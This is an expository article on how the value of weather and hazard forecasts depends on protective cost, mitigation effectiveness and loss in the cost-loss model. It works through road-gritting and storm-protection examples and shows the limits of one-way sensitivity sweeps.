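# Sensitivity of forecast value to cost, effectiveness and loss, and the limits of one-at-a-time analysis

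## The decision to protect and the value of a forecast

The value of a forecast is what a decision-maker saves, on average, by acting on it instead of on general experience. Researchers have studied it mostly through weather, such as frost in orchards, rain on drying fruit and ice on roads. An accurate forecast can still be worth nothing to a particular user, because the saving also depends on the cost of protection, its effectiveness (the share of the damage it prevents) and the loss (the damage that would occur without it). Users rarely know these three quantities exactly. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast's value changes when they change.

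*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens by quoting Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, who wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". In Murphy's view, forecasts gain value by influencing their users' decisions, so assessing that value has to start with the decision.

### One decision, four outcomes

A road authority must decide each winter evening whether to grit a road that may ice over. Richardson introduces the standard model with this example in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*. Gritting costs money whether or not ice forms, and ice on an untreated road costs money in accidents and delays.

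In an invented example, gritting one stretch of road costs $1,000 a night, which is the protective cost, C. Ice on the ungritted road does $10,000 of damage, which is the loss, L. Grit prevents 80 per cent of that damage, so the mitigation effectiveness, e, is 0.8, and the avoidable loss, A = eL, is $8,000. The remaining $2,000 of damage happens even if the road is gritted.

| | Ice forms | No ice |
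|---|---|---|
| Road gritted | Hit: C + (1 − e)L = $3,000 | False alarm: C = $1,000 |
| Road not gritted | Miss: L = $10,000 | Correct rejection: 0 |

Suppose the chance of ice tonight is p. Gritting then costs C + p(1 − e)L on average, and leaving the road alone costs pL. Gritting is cheaper when C is less than peL, which means p is greater than C/A, the cost-loss ratio r. In the example, r is 1,000/8,000, or 0.125, so the authority should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight.

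Acting on such low odds can be sensible even when it looks like overreaction. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated the ratio of cost to loss for the villagers in Aesop's fable. Responding to the boy costs an hour's work by six people at $10 each, or $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the ratio is 0.1. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as 90 per cent of his shouts could be false alarms.

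Much of the literature simplifies the top left cell of the table by setting e to 1, so that users who act and then meet the event lose only the cost of acting. NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a training page from the US weather service, makes this assumption, although it calls the loss in this cell a "mitigated loss". Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* starts from the same assumption but later drops it and gives each of the four outcomes its own cost. The threshold then becomes the cost of acting divided by A, the part of the loss that action can prevent. The formula for value keeps its form with C/A in place of C/L, so the model can still be used when protection is partial. A road authority that used L instead of A would act at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.125, and would grit on some nights when the expected saving was less than the cost.

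### Describing the forecast

The base rate, s, is the long-run frequency of the event. If ice forms on one winter night in ten, s is 0.1. Suppose the authority buys a yes/no forecast and grits on every "yes". The hit rate, H, is the share of icy nights on which it grits, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of ice-free nights on which it grits. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the same symbols and gives the frequency of each outcome as sH for hits, (1 − s)F for false alarms, s(1 − H) for misses and (1 − s)(1 − F) for correct rejections. If H is 0.8 and F is 0.05, a thousand nights bring 80 hits, 45 false alarms, 20 misses and 855 nights with neither grit nor ice.

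The phrase "false alarm rate" can be confusing in this literature. Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that no event follows. In the gritting example that share is 45 out of 125, or 36 per cent, while F is only 5 per cent. The two differ so much because ice-free nights are so common that even 5 per cent of them, 45 of the 900, make up a large share of the warnings.

Many forecasts are given as probabilities. A probability is calibrated if the event happens that often, so that ice forms on 30 per cent of the nights with a 30 per cent forecast. The rule of acting above r depends on calibration. If ice forms on only 10 per cent of those nights, an authority with a ratio of 0.125 will still grit on all of them and lose money. Richardson notes that forecasters can generally correct such biases by using past results to relabel the probabilities. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing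 module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) made a correction of this kind before computing the value of frost warnings, using a separate set of data to fit a non-decreasing curve relating raw probability to observed outcome.

Choosing a probability threshold for acting turns a probability forecast into a yes/no policy with its own H and F. A yes/no forecast can also be converted into probabilities. In the gritting example, ice follows 64 per cent of the "yes" forecasts (80 of 125) and about 2 per cent of the "no" forecasts (20 of 875). The ratio of 0.125 lies between these two figures, so the authority is right to follow the forecast on both kinds of night.

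### Three yardsticks

Without a forecast, the authority can still use the base rate. Gritting every night would cost an average of $1,200 a night: $1,000 for the grit, plus $2,000 of residual damage on one night in ten. Never gritting would cost an average of $1,000 a night, because the authority would bear the full loss on one night in ten. The default policy is the cheaper of the two, which here is never to grit.

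With a perfect forecast, the authority would send the lorries out only on icy nights, at an average cost of $300. On those nights it would still pay for grit and for the damage that grit fails to prevent. Palmer and Richardson attribute such forecasts to a hypothetical oracle.

The real forecast falls between these two. Over a thousand nights the 80 hits cost $240,000, the 45 false alarms $45,000 and the 20 misses $200,000, which makes $485 a night. The dollar value of the forecast is the default cost minus this, or $515 a night. Relative economic value, REV, divides that saving by the largest saving anyone could make:

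REV = (default cost − cost with the forecast) / (default cost − cost with a perfect forecast)

For the road authority this is 515/700, or about 0.74. A perfect forecast has an REV of 1, and one that is only as good as the default has an REV of 0. The score can also be negative, in which case the user is better off ignoring the forecast and using the default.

*A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) gives an example of partial protection in which a grid operator decides whether to send out de-icing crews. The expected cost was $69,064 under the default, $51,913 with the forecast and $39,055 with perfect information. The forecast was therefore worth $17,151 and had an REV of about 0.57.

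REV has no units, so it is useful for comparing forecasts but cannot by itself show how much to pay for one. If C and L both doubled, the gritting forecast would save $1,030 a night instead of $515, but its REV would stay at 0.74. To convert REV to money, one multiplies it by the savings from a perfect forecast. In Palmer and Richardson's example, perfect forecasts would save a European economy €100 billion, so a system with an REV of 0.2 would save €20 billion.

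Published REV figures are often best cases. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) tests a range of probability thresholds at each cost-loss ratio and keeps the one with the highest REV. The study states that this is potential value, and an authority that had committed to one threshold in advance could get less value from the forecast. REV also covers only choices between two actions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) treats it as a special case of a framework that allows any set of actions and costs and also checks whether the costs a user expects match the costs that follow.

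### Where the model came from, and who fits it

Richardson traces the cost-loss model to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on the effectiveness of weather warnings. In 1966, Murphy showed that if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average REV equals the Brier skill score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. In 1977, he used the model to compare base-rate information, yes/no forecasts and probability forecasts.

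The value score in its present form was developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, David Richardson recalls working on it there with Tim Palmer in the late 1990s. Ensemble forecasts, which estimate probabilities by running a model many times, were then new to many users, who wondered how to make a yes/no decision from a range of possibilities. A technical memorandum, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), described the work, and a journal article with the same title followed in 2000.

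Actual ratios are scarce. Richardson lists four activities for which somebody had estimated one:

- raisin drying, 0.03, from a 1962 study by Kolb and Rapp;
- orchards, 0.02 to 0.05, from Murphy's 1977 paper;
- fuel loading of aircraft, 0.01 to 0.12, from Leigh's 1995 study of forecasts for Sydney Airport;
- winter road gritting, 0.125, from Thornes and Stephenson's *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (2001).

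Estimates for four activities are limited evidence for a general claim, and the oldest dates from 1962. But all the ratios are low, which agrees with the economic expectation Richardson cites that low ratios are more common than high ones. Stephenson likewise takes 0.1 as typical for users of weather warnings. Richardson gives the ratios as C/L, in a model where protection prevents the whole loss. If an action costing 3 per cent of the loss prevented only half of it, the relevant ratio for the decision would be 0.06.

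A low ratio can prevent a user from benefiting from a forecast. Richardson plotted the value of ECMWF's single, non-ensemble forecast of more than 1 mm of rain, five days ahead, for the winter of 2001–02. Users with ratios near 0.3 could get up to 40 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing, and every activity in the list is below 0.2. Probability forecasts help more of the users with low ratios. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single AI forecast of unusually warm temperatures one day ahead had value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and an ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. A user with the raisin growers' ratio of 0.03 would gain only from the ensemble.

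An average over all possible users can hide this. For rain above 20 mm in a day, an event with a base rate of 0.02, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of only 0.06 for the ECMWF ensemble. The ensemble's REV nevertheless reached about 0.6 for the users it suited best, who all had low cost-loss ratios. The Brier score averages over users spread evenly across all ratios, and the forecast could offer little to most of them.

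### What a sensitivity analysis asks

Richardson concedes that users may not readily know their costs and losses. The aircraft figures alone vary by a factor of twelve. An analyst who computes a forecast's value from one set of numbers therefore has to check whether different numbers would change the recommended action, such as whether the authority should grit tonight. The analyst also has to check whether they would change the forecast's value enough to affect whether the authority should still pay for it next winter.

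A change in cost can alter the value of a forecast without altering the best decision. Suppose the cost of gritting doubles to $2,000. The ratio r rises to 0.25, which is still between the 2 per cent chance of ice after a "no" and the 64 per cent chance after a "yes", so the authority should grit on the same nights. But the value of the forecast drops from $515 to $390 a night, and its REV from 0.74 to 0.65. The authority should follow the forecast at any gritting cost between about $183 and $5,120, so someone who checked only the recommendation would call the result robust across that range. Yet the forecast is worth nothing at either end of the range and as much as $540 a night in between.

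Conversely, a changed recommendation near the threshold may look alarming in a sensitivity table even when little money depends on it. On a night with a calibrated 13 per cent chance of ice, the authority should grit at the original cost of $1,000, because the expected expense is $1,260 with gritting and $1,300 without. If gritting costs $1,100, r rises to 0.1375 and the authority should not grit. The changed decision saves only $60 that night, since gritting would raise the expected expense from $1,300 to $1,360.

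Published analyses do not always cover both the value of a forecast and the decision to protect. For instance, the sensitivity figure in *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* plots REV in a one-way sweep, varying dispatch cost, mitigation effectiveness and loss one at a time. These curves measure the forecast's value. To decide whether to send a crew out on a particular night, the operator has to compare that night's icing probability with r.

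## How cost, effectiveness and loss set the value

The ratio r sets the threshold for action and also determines what share of a perfect forecast's value a user can get (the REV). Protective cost, mitigation effectiveness and loss affect REV only through r, so a farmer and a power company with very different finances get the same REV from the same forecast if their ratios match. The dollar value depends on both r and the size of the avoidable loss.

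### From three parameters to one ratio

At an event probability of p, inaction costs pL on average and action costs C + p(1 − e)L, as in the gritting example. The expected saving from acting is therefore

pL − C − p(1 − e)L = peL − C = pA − C

The saving is positive when p is above the action threshold, r = C/A = C/(eL). Both options cost the same at p = r, so it makes no difference that some studies, such as *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs*, have users act when p is at least r, and others only when p is above r.

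The unavoidable part of the loss, (1 − e)L, has dropped out of the saving. It also drops out of the long-run averages. Since L is the sum of A and (1 − e)L, the average cost of each policy is:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | s(1 − e)L + sA |
| Always act | s(1 − e)L + C |
| Follow a perfect forecast | s(1 − e)L + sC |
| Follow the actual forecast | s(1 − e)L + [sH + (1 − s)F]C + s(1 − H)A |

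The bracket in the bottom row is the share of occasions on which the user acts, counting both hits and false alarms. The user pays C each time they act and loses A on each miss.

Every row contains s(1 − e)L, which in the gritting example is $200 a night. Dollar value and REV both come from differences between rows, so this amount cancels. Dividing the remaining terms by A gives

REV = {min(r, s) − r[sH + (1 − s)F] − s(1 − H)} / {min(r, s) − rs}

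where min(r, s) is the smaller of r and s. For a given forecast and event, r is the only quantity here that varies between users. Zhu and colleagues (2002) published this reduction in *The Economic Value of Ensemble-Based Weather Forecasts*, an article in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. They split the loss into a part that action can prevent and a part that it cannot, and divided the protective cost by the preventable part alone.

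The dollar value is the numerator of this fraction multiplied by A, so effectiveness and loss affect it only through their product, A. If ice did $20,000 of damage instead of $10,000 and grit prevented 40 per cent of it instead of 80, A would still be $8,000. The gritting forecast would still save $515 a night and have an REV of 0.74. The authority would be much worse off, since never gritting would cost $2,000 a night instead of $1,000, but no forecast could help it avoid the extra damage.

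Forecasters often use the reduction to avoid choosing dollar figures. In *MW-Nowcast*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Microsoft model that predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead. They set L to 1 and C to the cost-loss ratio, because value depends on the two "only through the cost-loss ratio". That holds for REV, but a user who wants a dollar value has to supply A. The reduction also assumes e is 1, so a user with partial protection has to read the curve further to the right, at C/(eL).

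### Two defaults and a change of sign

The default policy is never to act if r is above s and always to act if r is below s. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (Waters, Chen and Owens, 2026) applies the same rule to forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field.

When r is greater than s, the default is never to act, and subtracting the cost of following the forecast from the cost of never acting gives

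Dollar value = sH(A − C) − (1 − s)FC

Each hit saves the user the avoidable loss A but costs C for protection, a gain of A − C. Each false alarm wastes C. Misses do not appear in the formula, because the user would have suffered those losses anyway. In the gritting example, hits are worth 0.08 × $7,000 = $560 a night and false alarms cost 0.045 × $1,000 = $45, which leaves the $515 found earlier.

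When r is less than s, the default is always to act, and the same subtraction starts from the cost of constant protection:

Dollar value = (1 − s)(1 − F)C − s(1 − H)(A − C)

Here the forecast saves money by letting the user skip protection. Each correct rejection saves C, and each miss costs A − C, because the user saves C but gives up protection worth A. Hits and false alarms do not affect the savings, because the user would have paid for protection on those occasions anyway.

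The effects of cost and avoidable loss have opposite signs in the two cases. The table shows how much the dollar value changes for a one-dollar change in C or A, with H and F fixed, and gives the amounts for the gritting forecast.

| Change | r above s (default: never act) | r below s (default: always act) |
|---|---|---|
| C rises by $1 | Value falls by sH + (1 − s)F (12.5 cents) | Value rises by 1 − sH − (1 − s)F (87.5 cents) |
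| A rises by $1 | Value rises by sH (8 cents) | Value falls by s(1 − H) (2 cents) |

If gritting costs only $600 a night, the ratio is 0.075, below the base rate of 0.1, so an authority without a forecast would grit every night. The forecast saves it $365 a night. If the cost drops further to $400, the forecast saves only $190, because each night without gritting now saves less. The authority still gains from the lower cost. Its total cost with the forecast falls from $435 to $410 a night, but without the forecast it would fall much further, from $800 to $600.

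More effective protection can also lower or raise the forecast's value, depending on the cost of gritting. When gritting costs $400, raising e from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the value from $190 to $170 a night. At the original cost of $1,000, the same improvement increases the value from $515 to $595 a night.

Larger losses can also make a forecast less valuable. With gritting at $400 and e at 0.8, raising the damage from $10,000 to $12,000 lowers the forecast's value from $190 to $158. The authority already grits every night by default. If it follows the forecast instead, it skips gritting after every "no", and each wrong "no" costs it more when the damage is larger. Larger losses make the forecast more valuable only while r is above s.

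A planner dividing a budget between forecasts and protection should therefore find out whether the user's r is above or below the base rate, s. When r is above s, forecasts and better protection are complements, meaning that each makes the other worth more. When r is below s, they are substitutes, and adding the benefits of buying each alone will overstate the benefit of buying both.

### The limits of a forecast's usefulness

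If r is greater than 1, protection costs more than the loss it prevents. The user should then never act, even if the event is certain, so no forecast has any value. REV is undefined in this range because even a perfect forecast saves nothing.

In models with full protection, r exceeds 1 only if C exceeds L, which nearly all users would notice. With partial protection, r can exceed 1 even when C is a small fraction of L, because r stays below 1 only if e is greater than C/L. For example, if gritting a road costs $1,000 and would prevent less than 10 per cent of $10,000 in damage, the authority should not grit, whatever the forecast.

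Real forecasts lose their value well before r reaches 1. Setting the two dollar formulas to zero gives the limits for a yes/no forecast:

- The upper limit is sH/[sH + (1 − s)F], the share of "yes" forecasts that the event follows.
- The lower limit is s(1 − H)/[s(1 − H) + (1 − s)(1 − F)], the share of "no" forecasts that the event follows.

For the gritting forecast, these shares are 0.64 and about 0.023, so its value disappears when gritting costs reach $5,120 or fall to about $183. Beyond either limit, the authority should do the same thing whatever the forecast. Richardson notes that the range of ratios with positive value is related to the Clayton skill score, a measure of forecast quality. The score is the difference between the two shares, about 0.62 for gritting.

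Richardson's single forecast of more than 1 mm of rain had value only for ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. If the forecast fits the yes/no model, these limits imply that rain followed about 20 per cent of its "no" forecasts and 60 per cent of its "yes" forecasts. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 could not safely leave fruit uncovered after a "no" forecast, because rain would follow about one in five of them.

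Waters and colleagues found that a similar limit changed with the severity of the event. They compared two models that predict, an hour ahead, an index of electrical currents in the upper atmosphere near the poles. One used only average conditions in the solar wind, and the other also used measures of its turbulence. As the researchers raised the threshold for an event from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla, the ratio at which the simpler model lost its value fell steadily, while the ratio for the model with turbulence stayed roughly constant. Waters and colleagues describe the simpler model's decline as consistent with more false alarms or more missed events, but the formula for the upper limit implies specifically that a smaller share of the model's warnings came true.

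### Why REV peaks at the base rate

Dividing each dollar formula by the dollar value of a perfect forecast gives REV in a form that shows its shape. A perfect forecast is worth s(A − C) when r is above s and (1 − s)C when r is below s, so

for r above s: REV = H − F × [(1 − s)/s] × [r/(1 − r)]

for r below s: REV = 1 − F − (1 − H) × [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − r)/r]

REV rises with r below the base rate, because the deduction for misses shrinks, and falls with r above it, because the deduction for false alarms grows. The curve therefore peaks at r = s, where both formulas reduce to H − F. Richardson derives this result and identifies H − F as the Peirce skill score, which forecasters had long used to measure accuracy. For the gritting forecast the peak is 0.75, slightly above the 0.74 that the authority gets at its ratio of 0.125.

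A probability forecast can be used with several thresholds, each with its own H and F. The REV curve for every threshold peaks at r = s, so a user who always picks the best threshold also gets the highest REV there. That maximum is the largest H − F of any threshold.

The curve falls faster below its peak than above it here. Halving the gritting ratio from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts REV from 0.75 to 0.53, while doubling it to 0.2 cuts REV to 0.69. The fall below the peak is proportional to the miss rate, 1 − H, which is 0.2 here, and the fall above it is proportional to F, which is 0.05. Forecasts of rare events often miss a sizeable share of events but give false alarms on only a small share of the many occasions without one. For such forecasts, placing a user's ratio too close to the base rate matters more when the true ratio is below the base rate than when it is above.

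The peak has a simple explanation. At r = s, always acting and never acting cost the same on average, so a user without a forecast has no good reason to choose either. As r moves away from s, one of the two becomes clearly better and the user has less to gain from further information. A single formula for both sides of the base rate expresses this:

Dollar value = s(1 − s)(H − F)A − (share of occasions on which the forecast changes the action) × |C − sA|

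The quantity |C − sA| is the difference in average cost between always acting and never acting, which is $200 for gritting. The forecast changes the default decision on 12.5 per cent of nights, so the value is $540 − 0.125 × $200, or $515 again. If A and the forecast stay the same, the value is highest when C − sA is zero and falls linearly as C − sA moves away from zero in either direction.

Delquié (2008) proved a much more general version in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*. Information is worth most, in units of the decision-maker's utility, when they are indifferent between the options before receiving it, and it is worth less the more strongly they prefer one. The result holds under broad conditions for any attitude to risk and any level of wealth. For someone who cares only about average cost, the price worth paying for information follows the same pattern, and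 indifference occurs at r = s. Aversion to large losses would move the point of indifference.

Delquié concludes that the value of information should generally rise to a single peak and then fall as a feature of the decision changes. The cost-loss model follows this pattern for C, e and L. If the ratio starts high and the loss increases steadily, the forecast's dollar value rises until A reaches C/s, then falls. For the gritting forecast at the original cost and effectiveness, the peak is at a loss of $12,500, where the forecast saves $675 a night.

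In *The Determinants of Information Value* (1981), Hilton brought together general results on what makes information valuable. He found that some features of the information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and the decision-maker do not. In the cost-loss model, if r is below 1, a higher H or a lower F raises the forecast's value whichever default applies. C, e, L and the base rate, which describe the decision, can each raise or lower it. Hilton's finding therefore rules out general statements such as "forecasts are worth more when protection is cheaper". The direction can still be predicted in a particular case, because in this model it changes only at r = s.

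### Value curves in practice

The value curves in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) have the predicted shape. For temperatures at weather stations, the study defined an unusually warm event as one above the local 90th percentile, so the base rate is about 0.1. The main points on the curves for forecasts one day ahead are:

| Forecast | Value begins at r | Peak REV, near r = 0.1 | Value ends at r |
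|---|---|---|---|
| Single yes/no forecast | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.01 | about 0.7 | 0.71 |

The peaks are much closer to the lower limits than to the upper ones. With the single forecast, a user with a ratio of 0.1 gets almost half the value of a perfect forecast, but a user with a ratio of 0.05 gets nothing. The ensemble's lower limit is much lower because on some days its probabilities are close to zero, and users with cheap protection can safely go without it on those days. By day ten, the single forecast's peak value was at most 0.05, while the ensemble's was still above 0.25.

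The value curve peaks at a lower ratio for rarer events. Before a severe storm, power companies can ask other companies for repair crews and station them where they expect damage. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) used AI weather forecasts to predict outages in 2,491 US counties. They counted an outage as an event if at least 5 per cent of a county's homes lost power for at least a day. In 2024, the test year, the base rate was 0.0227 and the value curve peaked at a ratio of 0.022. The peak REV was 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.302 for forecasts five days ahead.

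The dollar values in the same study are much less certain. Stationing crews early shortens outages but does not prevent them. Golkar and colleagues did not know how much it shortens them, so they tried reductions in outage time from 10 to 50 per cent (e in this model). They also varied the value of the lost electricity from $500 to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, which changes L. They then estimated how much more outage cost companies would avoid by sending crews three days ahead instead of five. The central estimate for the test year's worst storm periods was $21.7 million, with a range of $4.3 million to $217 million. These figures are proportional to eL, so a fivefold range in e and a tenfold range in L combine into a fiftyfold range.

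Golkar and colleagues recommend reading their results mainly through the value curve, because drawing it requires no assumption about the value of lost electricity. But a company has to know its own ratio, r, to find its place on the curve, and r depends on both e and L. If A is uncertain by a factor of fifty, so is r. The study defines the ratio as protective cost divided by the whole loss, but if crews shorten outages by a quarter, the ratio that matters for the decision is four times as high. That would move a company from the peak at 0.022 to 0.088.

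The researchers also calculated the break-even cost, which is the highest cost at which stationing crews would pay for itself. With crews sent three days ahead, it was $1,546 per county per day under the central assumptions and $15,457 with the highest values of both uncertain quantities. A company that knows what its crews cost can compare that cost with the break-even cost, so it needs to estimate e and L only well enough to judge which is higher.

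### A three-level example

The gritting forecast has only two possible outputs, so when cost or effectiveness changes, there are few alternatives to following it. A slightly more complex example shows the effect of changing the threshold. Suppose a firm decides each morning whether to protect an outdoor site against a storm. A storm does $400,000 of damage to an unprotected site, and protection costs $50,000 and prevents 60 per cent of that damage. The avoidable loss is 0.6 × $400,000 = $240,000, so r is 50,000/240,000, or about 0.208.

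The firm receives a calibrated forecast that takes one of three values:

| Storm probability | Share of days | Expected saving from protecting, pA − C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70% | −$45,200 |
| 0.13 | 20% | −$18,800 |
| 0.60 | 10% | $94,000 |

The base rate is the average of the three probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs: 0.014 + 0.026 + 0.060 = 0.10. It is below r, so without a forecast the firm would never protect the site and would lose an average of $40,000 a day. Always protecting it would cost $66,000 a day.

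With the forecast, the firm should act only when the probability is 0.60. It then acts before 60 per cent of storms, so H is 0.6, and on 4 of every 90 days without a storm, so F is about 0.044. The dollar value is

0.06 × $190,000 − 0.04 × $50,000 = $9,400 a day

which is also the $94,000 saving in the table multiplied by the 10 per cent of days on which the firm collects it. The average cost falls from $40,000 to $30,600. A perfect forecast would reduce it to $21,000, a saving of $19,000, so the REV is 9,400/19,000, or 49 per cent. The unavoidable damage averages $16,000 a day under every policy, including the one based on the perfect forecast.

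A firm that left effectiveness out of the threshold and simply divided C by L would get a ratio of 0.125, so it would also protect the site on days when the forecast probability is 0.13. It would lose an average of $18,800 on each of those days, and the forecast's value would drop from $9,400 to $5,640 a day. An error of the same size that did not move the ratio across 0.13 would cost the firm nothing, because the firm would still protect the site on the same days.

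The firm's ratio is about twice the base rate, so cheaper protection, more effective protection or a larger loss would make the forecast more valuable. The highest possible REV for the firm's forecast is 0.62, for a user with a ratio of 0.10 who acts on days when the forecast probability is 0.13 or 0.60. The gritting authority gets a higher REV than the firm, 0.74 against 0.49, but the firm's forecast saves about 18 times as much money each time, mainly because its avoidable loss is 30 times as large.

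## Changing one parameter at a time

The storm forecast saves the firm $9,400 a day if protection costs $50,000 and prevents 60 per cent of $400,000 in damage. The firm probably knows none of these figures exactly. Analysts usually use a one-way sweep to test how much errors in the figures matter. They vary one parameter over a range, hold the others at their base values and recalculate the result at each step.

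Many analysts change only one parameter at a time. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 journal articles on real options, a method of valuing the flexibility in investment projects. All the articles mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. About two-thirds varied one input at a time and 22 per cent varied two together. Only four varied all the inputs at once and measured the influence of each.

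### Tornado diagrams and spider plots

A sweep needs a low and a high value for each parameter. YHEC's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016), a glossary entry from the York Health Economics Consortium, recommends plausible extremes, preferably backed by evidence or, failing that, by an expert. Pannell (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models*, suggests a range wide enough that the true value has only a 10 per cent chance of lying outside it. He advises against moving every parameter by the same 10 or 20 per cent, because some are much more uncertain than others. His later guide, *Sensitivity analysis with economic models* (Pannell Discussions, 2008), adds that the range should be "a bit wider than you think".

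To make a tornado diagram, the analyst calculates the result at the low and high value of each parameter and draws a horizontal bar between the two. A vertical line marks the base result. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, forming a funnel. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) treats the length of a bar as a measure of sensitivity. On this reading, managers need to attend to the inputs with long bars and can ignore the rest.

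A spider plot has one line for each parameter. The horizontal axis shows the percentage change in the parameter, the vertical axis shows the result, and all the lines cross at the base case. A steep line means small changes matter, and a bend means the effect of a change depends on how far the parameter has already moved. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts. A tornado diagram can summarise many variables, while a spider plot shows more about a few, including how far each would have to move to reach a break-even point.

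The spider diagram in Pannell's article varies each parameter over its realistic range, so its lines have different lengths. It therefore avoids Kozlova and Yeomans's objection that a spider plot moves every input by the same percentages, which they say is rarely realistic. Percentage changes are also undefined for a parameter with a base value of zero, and they can take a parameter past a natural limit. The firm's effectiveness of 0.6, for example, can rise by at most 67 per cent, because no action can prevent more than the whole loss.

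### The storm forecast, swept by half

The table shows the effect of raising and lowering each of the firm's parameters by 50 per cent. Under its adapted rule, the firm recalculates r after every change and protects the site whenever the storm probability exceeds r. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, credit Howard with calling this closed-loop analysis in 1968. Open-loop analysis keeps the original strategy instead.

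| Change | r | Protects when the probability is | Dollar value | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.208 | 0.60 | $9,400 | 0.49 |
| C falls to $25,000 | 0.104 | 0.13 or 0.60 | $13,140 | 0.61 |
| C rises to $75,000 | 0.313 | 0.60 | $6,900 | 0.42 |
| e falls to 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.60 | $2,200 | 0.31 |
| e rises to 0.9 | 0.139 | 0.60 | $16,600 | 0.54 |
| L falls to $200,000 | 0.417 | 0.60 | $2,200 | 0.31 |
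| L rises to $600,000 | 0.139 | 0.60 | $16,600 | 0.54 |

In a tornado diagram of these dollar values, effectiveness and loss would have the longest bars, at $14,400 each, because the same percentage change in either one changes A by the same amount. The bar for protective cost would be $6,240 long.

Every value in the table is positive, so the firm should use the forecast in all these cases if it is free. If the supplier charged $5,000 a day, the firm would gain $4,400 a day in the base case but lose $2,800 a day if protection were half as effective. The firm would break even on the purchase if effectiveness fell to about 0.42, which is 31 per cent below the base value, or if protective cost rose by 88 per cent, to $94,000.

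The length of a bar also depends on the range the analyst chose. Suppose the firm has good insurance records and knows the storm damage to within 10 per cent. The forecast's value then runs from $7,960 to $10,840 as L varies, and the bar for loss shrinks to $2,880. Loss drops from joint first place to last, although the model and the base case are the same. A tornado diagram with uniform ranges therefore ranks parameters by their influence per percentage point. To decide which parameter is worth investigating, the firm needs ranges that reflect what it knows about each one.

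### Errors, break-even points and direction

Pannell lists searching for errors as one use of sensitivity analysis, and the cost-loss model suits it because several of the model's results are known in advance. Raising C to A must make the forecast worthless, and equal percentage changes in e and L must give equal dollar values. If those dollar values differ, the spreadsheet has a mistake, such as including effectiveness in the threshold but omitting it from the costs.

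Setting e to zero provides another check. Protection then prevents nothing, so the best policy is never to act, with or without a forecast, and the average cost is sL. Dividing that cost by L should give the stated base rate. If it doesn't, the costs and the base rate are inconsistent.

One-way sweeps are also a good way to find break-even points. Pannell gives the example of a model of farms in Western Australia, in which pasture was the best use of one type of soil. With everything else unchanged, crops would match pasture only if the wheat price rose by 50 per cent or the wool price fell by 80 per cent. A farmer who cannot predict the wheat price may still be confident that it will not rise by half.

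For the storm forecast, the adapted rule gives three points of interest along each parameter's range. At r = 0.60 the firm stops protecting even on its highest forecast, and at r = 0.02 it protects every day, so the forecast is worthless at both points. Between them, as r falls past s, the default policy changes from never protecting to always protecting.

| Parameter | r = 0.60 | r = s = 0.10 | r = 0.02 |
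|---|---|---|---|
| C | $144,000 (+188%) | $24,000 (−52%) | $4,800 (−90%) |
| e | 0.208 (−65%) | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| L | $138,889 (−65%) | $833,333 (+108%) | $4,166,667 (+942%) |

The forecast has positive value at every point between the outer columns. If the firm trusts its figures for cost and loss and is sure that protection prevents at least a quarter of the damage, it can be confident that the forecast has value. Effectiveness has no entries in the last two columns because they would require values above 1.

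Near the base case, the sweeps also show the direction and size of each effect. The firm protects on 10 per cent of days, so a $1 rise in C lowers the forecast's value by 10 cents. On 6 per cent of all days, the firm protects and a storm follows, so a $1 rise in A raises the value by 6 cents. A 1 per cent rise in e or L raises the value by about 1.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in C lowers it by about 0.5 per cent. Pannell recommends these percentage measures, which economists call elasticities, for comparing parameters with different units.

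These slopes hold only while the firm protects on the same days and the default stays the same. The line for C on a spider plot bends at $31,200, where r falls below 0.13 and the firm starts protecting on days with the middle forecast. At a cost of $25,000, protecting on those days adds $1,240 to the forecast's value. The lines for e and L do not bend within the 50 per cent range.

A more important change happens just outside that range, at C = $24,000, where r equals s and the forecast's value peaks at $13,440. Below that cost, the firm would protect every day if it had no forecast, and the forecast's value falls as protection gets cheaper, reaching $7,140 at C = $15,000. The 50 per cent sweep stops at $25,000, just $1,000 short of the reversal, so anyone reading the results would conclude that cheaper protection makes the forecast more valuable. None of the sweeps in the table crosses r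 = s or comes near r = 1, where protection costs as much as it saves.

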